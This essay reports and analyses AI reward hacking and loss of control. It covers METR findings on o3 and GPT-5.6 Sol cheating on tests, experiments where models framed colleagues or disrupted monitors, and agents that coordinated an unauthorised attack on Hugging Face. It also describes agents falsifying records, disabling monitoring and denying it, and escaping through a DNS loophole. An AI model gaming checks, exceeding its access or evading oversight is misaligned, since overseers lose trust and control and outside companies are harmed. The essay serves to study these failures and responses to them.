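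In another game, agents flew a plane and earned reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some came closer to behaving as the Lebowski theorem predicts, because they found a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level and still collected their reward. But larger networks typically just flew better, which also served the designers' real aim.

Some of the failures don't look like cheating. As the networks that gave insulin to a simulated diabetic patient grew larger, the risk to the patient's health fell. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had defined the patient's real aim as low cost. The traffic cases are better evidence, and they also show how easily a designer could miss the problem. In most of the environments, the faulty reward and the true one tended to rise and fall together, even when the agent had learned to exploit the difference.

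### Cheating and knowing it

Language models can cheat even when they know full well what people want. In 2025, METR tested OpenAI's o3 on software tasks and found that it cheated in 0.7% of attempts at one large set. On a set of AI research tasks, it cheated in about 30% of attempts, including every attempt at one task. The model could read the whole scoring program for the research tasks, which may have prompted it to cheat, and those tasks may also have been harder.

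In one task, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program looked up the answer the scoring software had already calculated and prevented that software from timing it properly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

Loosemore expected a capable AI to treat a mismatch between its plan and people's wishes as its own error. o3 recognised the mismatch and cheated anyway. It may have recognised the mismatch only when asked, but reminding it beforehand made little difference. When METR added instructions to solve one task as intended, or not to cheat, o3 still planned to cheat in most attempts. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.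 METR concedes that this story was somewhat contrived and that o3 may not have believed it.

People who attempted METR's tasks could earn more by scoring higher, yet METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. A few failed to start their clocks on time, which is an easier way to cheat.

METR considered the cheating it had seen relatively benign. The faulty programs usually failed in obvious ways, and o3 openly described what it was doing. METR could imagine cases where such behaviour would cause serious harm, but found them rather contrived.

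### A measurement spoiled by cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and couldn't settle on a figure. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model used its early submissions to find out about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

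METR normally counts an attempt that cheats as a failure, but it could instead count the attempt as a success or leave it out. Suppose a model attempts a long task eight times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats four times. The table shows how each rule affects this example and METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| How METR treats cheating | Success rate in the invented example | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
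|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 25% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | 75% | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR doesn't regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data on several informative long tasks, so the upper end of that interval is more than five working years. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR judged from other test results and the long-term trend that the model's skills were not far beyond those of the best existing models.

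Cheating makes it harder to tell how close an AI is to a dangerous capability. If an AI cheats on a 40-hour task, nobody learns whether it could have done the task honestly. Finding a weakness in a test environment is also similar to finding one in a company's network, so some attempts that METR marks as failures may be the most informative about danger.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed the cheating and several attempts to conceal misconduct, and had told METR. METR therefore thought that something worse, such as systematic power-seeking, would probably be noticed too. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's text, and METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

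### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

In 2025, METR was more worried that training which rewards cheating could also encourage other misconduct. Researchers can test this by teaching a model to cheat and checking what else changes.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated an Anthropic experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. They used four models that anyone can download, set them programming problems and left three loopholes in the scoring. In one version, they described the loopholes in the instructions and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to use the loopholes under most training settings.

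In another version, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing the loopholes, such as news articles and blog posts. Only the two models from the Olmo family then learned to cheat. The researchers trained each of these twice, with different random starting conditions, and tested them for other misconduct:

| Model | Average across all misconduct tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
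|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

A model that frames a colleague in 65% of trials is clearly doing more than exploiting loopholes in programming problems. But the same model did so much less often in its second run, and most of the increase in misconduct came from that one test. The documents may also have contributed, since misconduct in two of the four models rose after they studied the documents but before they trained on the programming problems. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the models learned to cheat consistently but that the wider misconduct was inconsistent.

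The spread was even weaker when models discovered the loopholes themselves. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide variety of programming tasks that they could cheat on. Both came to cheat frequently. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it began, and it found a way to make every test appear to pass, which the researchers had thought impossible.

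The models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, including a chess test, but they usually weren't very persistent, and often stopped after trying the first trick they thought of. They scored about zero on tests of wider misconduct, such as sabotage and helping malicious users, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, which it had also done before the training.

Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to make the problem worse. Partway through training, they told the models that cheating was unsafe and completely unacceptable, while continuing to reward it. They thought a model that learned to ignore this warning might start ignoring other rules too. The models briefly cheated less, then resumed, and their wider behaviour hardly changed.

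The researchers' best guess is that the models had learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive to get reward. They caution that nearly all the tasks involved software and that their training may have been too weak. Both models did begin to misbehave more widely when the researchers trained them directly on examples of bad behaviour.

These experiments support the view that an AI can cheat habitually and otherwise behave normally. But the training tasks in both had loopholes, and a model that can cheat within its task has little reason to look outside it. The results therefore don't show what an agent would do if it couldn't find an easy cheat.

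### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of problems that measures how well an AI can exploit weaknesses in software. To solve each problem, an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them used the unauthorised message board mentioned earlier to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

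The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process the company's datasets, OpenAI reports. They obtained passwords, other credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. The incident didn't affect OpenAI's customer data.

An internal research model did most of this. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in a summary that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity.

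No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the agents don't seem to have been trying to damage it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). He thought it was exploring what it could do, with some caution.

The two main accounts differ slightly on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were searching for solutions that would let them cheat on their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked so that they could trick it. METR's account fits the agents' reasoning better, because many of them were already convinced that their tasks had no solution to find. The investigators had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, but they had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often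 unreliable.

### Cheating after the cheat had worked

According to Greenblatt, the agents found a way to cheat within four hours by working out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to believe the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and passed. They attacked Hugging Face about three days later, and the attack did not improve their scores.

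This exposes a gap in the Lebowski theorem, which assumes that an AI knows when its cheat has worked. An agent that isn't sure has a reason to continue, and its next attempt may do more harm than the last. Cohen makes a similar argument about an AI that tries to protect its reward from interference, though these agents were trying to get a score they didn't yet have.

The attack doesn't prove that the agents wanted reward for its own sake. METR noted in 2025 that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations, and the same was presumably true of this evaluation. The agents may have been repeating what had worked in training. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the surrounding systems had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had then reinforced them.

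Task difficulty mattered a lot. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of these tasks had no solution, which ExploitGym's creators hadn't realised.

The agents that drove the incident also used an unusually large amount of reasoning. In the experiments described earlier, more reasoning made GPT-5.6 Sol a more faithful shopping agent, but on a task with no solution, the extra reasoning gave agents more time to try increasingly risky strategies.

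Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tests, because the others would learn something from the result. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments and used recruiters to find agents with little of their budget left and persuade them to take part. The goal of passing one's own test can't explain such sacrifices. OpenAI thinks the agents got the habit of communicating from training that allowed them to work together, and then adopted goals from one another.

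METR looked at 533 agents that were active on the message board before and during the attack and found that over 90% quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. One agent hesitated because nobody had authorised it to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission.

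A few agents refused to take part. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical", and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. The collective was also badly organised. Agents blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and by July 13 they still hadn't found a general way to trick the scorer. Their failures were fairly incoherent, as Sohl-Dickstein would expect, but the agents still got into Hugging Face.

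METR also found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified part of those records. The examples it saw were small tests, and their stated purpose was always to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt adds that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But people use the same records to find out what an agent has done, so a trick that works on a scorer could also mislead people.

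### How much the missing safeguards explain

The conditions of the test made an attack more likely. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure the models' full abilities, and the research model was a prototype it never intended to release. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the result is good evidence that ordinary users faced a much smaller risk.

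The agents were also working on a hacking test. METR had suggested in 2025 that a model might treat such tests as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. This probably explains some of the behaviour, but a similar problem had occurred in ordinary work. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task by asking it to complete a spreadsheet that depended on documents it couldn't open. The agent thought about it for a long time, then tried and failed to get internet access that it wasn't allowed to have.

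Most cheating is much less serious than this. OpenAI says that most of the cheats it sees are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website, though they have become more complex as models have improved. The effect on other people depends largely on where the shortcut is. If it is in the test files, the worst likely result is bad code, but if an agent thinks the shortcut is on another company's server, it may harm that company, which knows nothing about the test.

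### Rare behaviour among many agents

Companies run so many agents that behaviour can be rare and still happen regularly. Suppose each agent has a probability *q* of starting something serious, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *N* agents does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

The figures below are invented, apart from the hundredfold difference between the rows, which follows OpenAI's result.

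| Chance per agent | 1 agent | 20,000 agents | 2 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000, without the usual safeguards | 0.01% | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million, with them | 0.0001% | 2% | 86% |

The safeguards make a single large test fairly safe, but a company that ran a hundred tests of that size would face about as much risk in total as one test carried without them. Real agents also don't behave independently. At Hugging Face, a single agent found the first way into the company's data and shared it, and hundreds of others were using it within hours. When agents can communicate, one that misbehaves may be enough to draw in the rest. If developers can isolate the agents from each other, a rare failure is more likely to stay small.

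The damage at Hugging Face fell far short of a catastrophe. One of METR's investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last that people will get. That seems too pessimistic if agents keep cheating as openly as they have so far. But METR was concerned about agents inside AI companies even before the attack. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concludes that such agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

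The agents' goal also limited the harm. They were looking for information about a scorer, so they only needed to read and copy data. If they had believed their scores depended on shutting down Hugging Face's servers, they could have used the same skills to do much more damage.

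## Whether early failures are noticed and corrected

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did limited damage, so OpenAI had a chance to correct the problem before it built stronger models. An early failure like this protects people only if someone notices it, works out why it happened, and makes changes that still work on those models.

### Noticing a failure

OpenAI may have had a warning before the attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), his complaint alleges that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, when agents were looking for weaknesses in their test environment. OpenAI allegedly thought the agents' behaviour was part of the test and carried on. No court has ruled on the claim, but the mistake would be easy to make, since agents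 taking a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had also left some training runs and tests in which models used tools unmonitored, having concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. It has since built a broader system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any visible reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

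On 20 September, a research model in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions through a loophole in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. This was much faster than OpenAI had noticed an escape before, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

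The public often learned of failures later. Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Later that month, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents under a new reporting framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By November, California was alleging that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (KPBS, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to Infobae, the company had made 27 cases public.

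These figures don't measure how serious the other cases were. Some of those cases may also be old incidents that OpenAI found only when it reviewed its records. That review has led it to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Agents can also damage the monitoring itself. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that some agents weakened OpenAI's internal monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified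 the repairs.

### Working out what went wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI developers can learn from failures as other engineers do. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaky cooling line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. Six of its seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. They say that when an AI misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what inside the network produced it. They give the example of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases that they say led to psychosis and suicide.

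The investigations into the July attack went further than this account would predict. METR worked out the agents' goals from their written reasoning, and OpenAI found a training run that had reinforced the habit of searching for hidden files. This finding gives developers something specific to change, but it doesn't explain how the network stores the habit or whether different training would produce a similar one.

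People also disagree about how far back to trace the cause. Inc. Russia (2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation as an unusual combination of test conditions, a very persistent model and interaction among agents. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta calls the attack the predictable result of a company culture that puts growth and speed before safety. Both could be right. If the combination was a one-off, better test conditions might be enough to prevent a repeat, but the later incidents make that hard to believe.

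OpenAI did learn from another early failure that summer. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use, in ways OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. People who expect early, visible failures hope developers will respond this way. But developers can build such tests only from failures that someone has already noticed.

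### Pausing and starting again

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It said this was not a pause on all research, training or products. The September escape came about a month later. OpenAI paused again and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's count of 11 days for this second pause, while California counts five. OpenAI probably counts from the day of the escape, and California from the public announcement five days later.

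Other decisions had a longer effect. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the whole industry to control its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

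Companies responded more strongly in 2026 than the world had to earlier warnings, which Yudkowsky and Soares said in 2025 had met with "a collective shrug". They gave up weeks of training despite fierce competition, and withheld at least one model because testing had exposed a flaw. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI did not make resuming conditional on proof that its models were no longer disposed to escape.

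Most of OpenAI's work during the September pause concerned barriers. After the July attack, it had cut many of the connections between its training environments and the internet but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its own defences, and they found weaknesses in almost every one of those remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and now trains its most capable models without internet access. It reported no route out that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, but a route that is harder to exploit may still exist.

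OpenAI says it will keep its models' internet access blocked until it has adequate safeguards, and cites the current state of alignment research as one reason. It can't yet rely on how the models would behave with access.

Outsiders are becoming more involved too. California is seeking court orders and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation, while OpenAI objects that the state is singling it out for a problem every major developer has. In November, OpenAI also agreed to give four organisations access to its internal systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will examine models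 while they train. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold some material.

### Warnings that are easy to explain away

Yudkowsky and Soares think people may never get a clear warning, because failures by weak AIs look minor. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't do a tenth of the damage. It rarely tries to escape, perhaps only in an artificial experiment, and someone can always suggest that it was playing a role. Each new attempt is only slightly worse than the last, so people get used to them.

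A real disaster might not help either. They argue that a superintelligent AI wouldn't blunder in a way that let people stop it, so any disaster people survive would come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist used an AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might reply that the danger lay in the wrong people using AI, and that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say that a smarter one would have recognized the trick. Investigators might also never establish that an AI had helped.

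OpenAI's response to the July attack partly fits this prediction. The company expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. That may be sensible, because people can't review every action of thousands of agents, but it means the company is responding to a failure of capable AIs by depending on more capable ones.

The supplement also compares AI with the Covid pandemic. Governments did not ban the most dangerous virus research, even though the virus may have leaked from a laboratory. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a shock helps only if people have a suitable response ready. California's lawsuit is a small example of a ready response, since Bonta could bring it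 under existing laws on public nuisance and unfair competition.

Their argument is strongest for an AI that nobody could stop. It matters less for the agents companies already run, because a failure by one skilled hacking agent is direct evidence about the next. If titotal is right that the most overconfident AI acts first, even fairly strong AIs might give people a warning.

### What testing leaves behind

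One objection to titotal's model is that developers will filter out the AIs most likely to give a warning. Companies test their models because they fear a scandal, and clumsy misbehaviour is easiest to catch. The models that pass are therefore more likely to hide their flaws well. The public sees few failures and relaxes, until a model that is already capable of causing a catastrophe fails.

The numbers below are invented. They start with 1,000 flawed AIs, most of them clumsy, and follow how many would pass each test.

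| | Clumsy | Careful | Very good at hiding flaws | Share that are very good at hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 700 | 250 | 50 | 5% |
| Pass an ordinary test | 7 | 100 | 45 | 30% |
| Pass a stricter test | 1 | 25 | 40 | 61% |

The ordinary test removes 99% of the AIs that would have failed publicly but only 10% of the best liars. It doesn't create any new liars, so the number of these falls from 50 to 45, and far fewer flawed AIs remain overall. People are therefore safer with the test than without it. They would go wrong only if they took the lack of public failures as evidence that the remaining AIs were harmless.

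The result is worse if developers retrain the AIs that fail instead of discarding them. Suppose they retrain the 693 clumsy AIs that the ordinary test catches, and one in ten learns to hide its flaw instead of losing it. That adds about 69 good liars to the 45 that passed, making about 114, more than twice as many as at the start. METR raised a similar worry about the successors to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The argument holds only if the AIs best at hiding are also the most dangerous, and the July agents don't fit that pattern. They were skilled enough to break into another company, yet they left thousands of messages about it. Developers can also preserve the warnings by publishing what their tests catch. If the public learns about only 27 of more than 80 losses of control, some warnings are missing because the company didn't disclose them.

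### Whether delaying a failure makes it worse

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take the worry about safety measures much further. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder to refuse.

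Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power that AI can be expected to have when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

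It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't object to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

An optimist would say that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. They add that near-perfect safety takes ever greater precision, while causing damage takes none. AI might help with safety as much as it adds to the danger, but the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

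Others accept that safety measures make the first failure worse but argue that people might learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one. The philosophers answer that if safety measures are a bad idea in one attempt to develop AI, they are a bad idea in every attempt, and that institutions apply lessons slowly. They admit that they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks only a severe first failure would end AI development for good.

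They also discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, because the town is now hit first, but it obviously saves lives. They accept that reasoning when the later attacks are certain to happen, but reply that an early AI disaster might lead to precautions that prevent a later one.

Another proposal challenges the second premise by limiting the damage when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues think that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it, and that measures to limit damage may also delay the failure. They make an exception for measures that are good at both delaying failure and limiting damage. For example, handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell.

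Their replies show that safety measures will probably never be perfect, but delay can be worthwhile even with an imperfect chance of a lasting solution. The following calculation, which isn't theirs, shows how large that chance must be. Suppose a failure this year would do 1 unit of damage, and the damage grows by a factor of *g* each year. Each year there is a probability *h* of a failure. If there isn't one, there is a probability *s* that people find a permanent solution before the next year. The expected damage from the first failure is

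*h* / (1 − *g*(1 − *s*)(1 − *h*))

as long as *g*(1 − *s*)(1 − *h*) is less than 1. The table uses *g* = 1.2, so the damage grows by 20% a year.

| Chance of failure each year | No permanent solution possible | 30% chance of one each year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.86 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 0.68 |
| 20% | 5.00 | 0.61 |

Making failure less likely each year increases the expected damage in the middle column, as the philosophers claim, but reduces it in the last column. The effect reverses when *g*(1 − *s*) equals 1. If the damage grows 20% a year, delay helps when people have more than a 1 in 6 chance each year of solving the problem permanently. If the damage doubled every year, they would need a better than even chance.

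OpenAI's repairs let the company go back to training more powerful models. Whether the repairs were worth making depends on what people do with the extra time.

### Correcting the cause

A developer can stop an agent from escaping without correcting what makes it try. Suppose 100 agents face an impossible task, 20 try to escape and 5 succeed. If the developer blocks the network, none may succeed, but 20 may still try. Retraining the agents on the tricks they used may stop those tricks but leave the agents looking for new ones. If the developer has corrected the cause, attempts of every kind should become rare, including kinds the retraining did not include.

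Developers should therefore count attempts as well as successes, and keep some tests out of training. Even a fall in attempts can be misleading. For example, OpenAI's models were far less likely to attack computer systems when run with ChatGPT's instructions and software, but the same models could go back to their old behaviour without them.

OpenAI says it is also changing the training itself, by improving its reward models (AI systems that score other models' behaviour) and by training its models to be more honest and to exploit fewer weaknesses in scoring. These changes address the likely cause much more directly. But if a developer trains a model against the same monitors it uses to watch it, fewer alerts could mean that the model behaves better or that it has learned what the monitors miss. A separate monitor not used in training would help distinguish between the two.

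OpenAI could also test the suspected cause directly by training two otherwise identical models and rewarding only one for searching for hidden files. If both tried to break out when given an impossible task, that reward would not be the main explanation. If only the rewarded model did, OpenAI would have a good reason to remove such rewards, and could then check whether the change still worked in a larger model.

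The outside assessors could do part of this work, since OpenAI has agreed to share training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. They could give each copy an impossible task in a sealed environment to find out when the attempts to escape began and whether later training removed them or only made them harder to detect.
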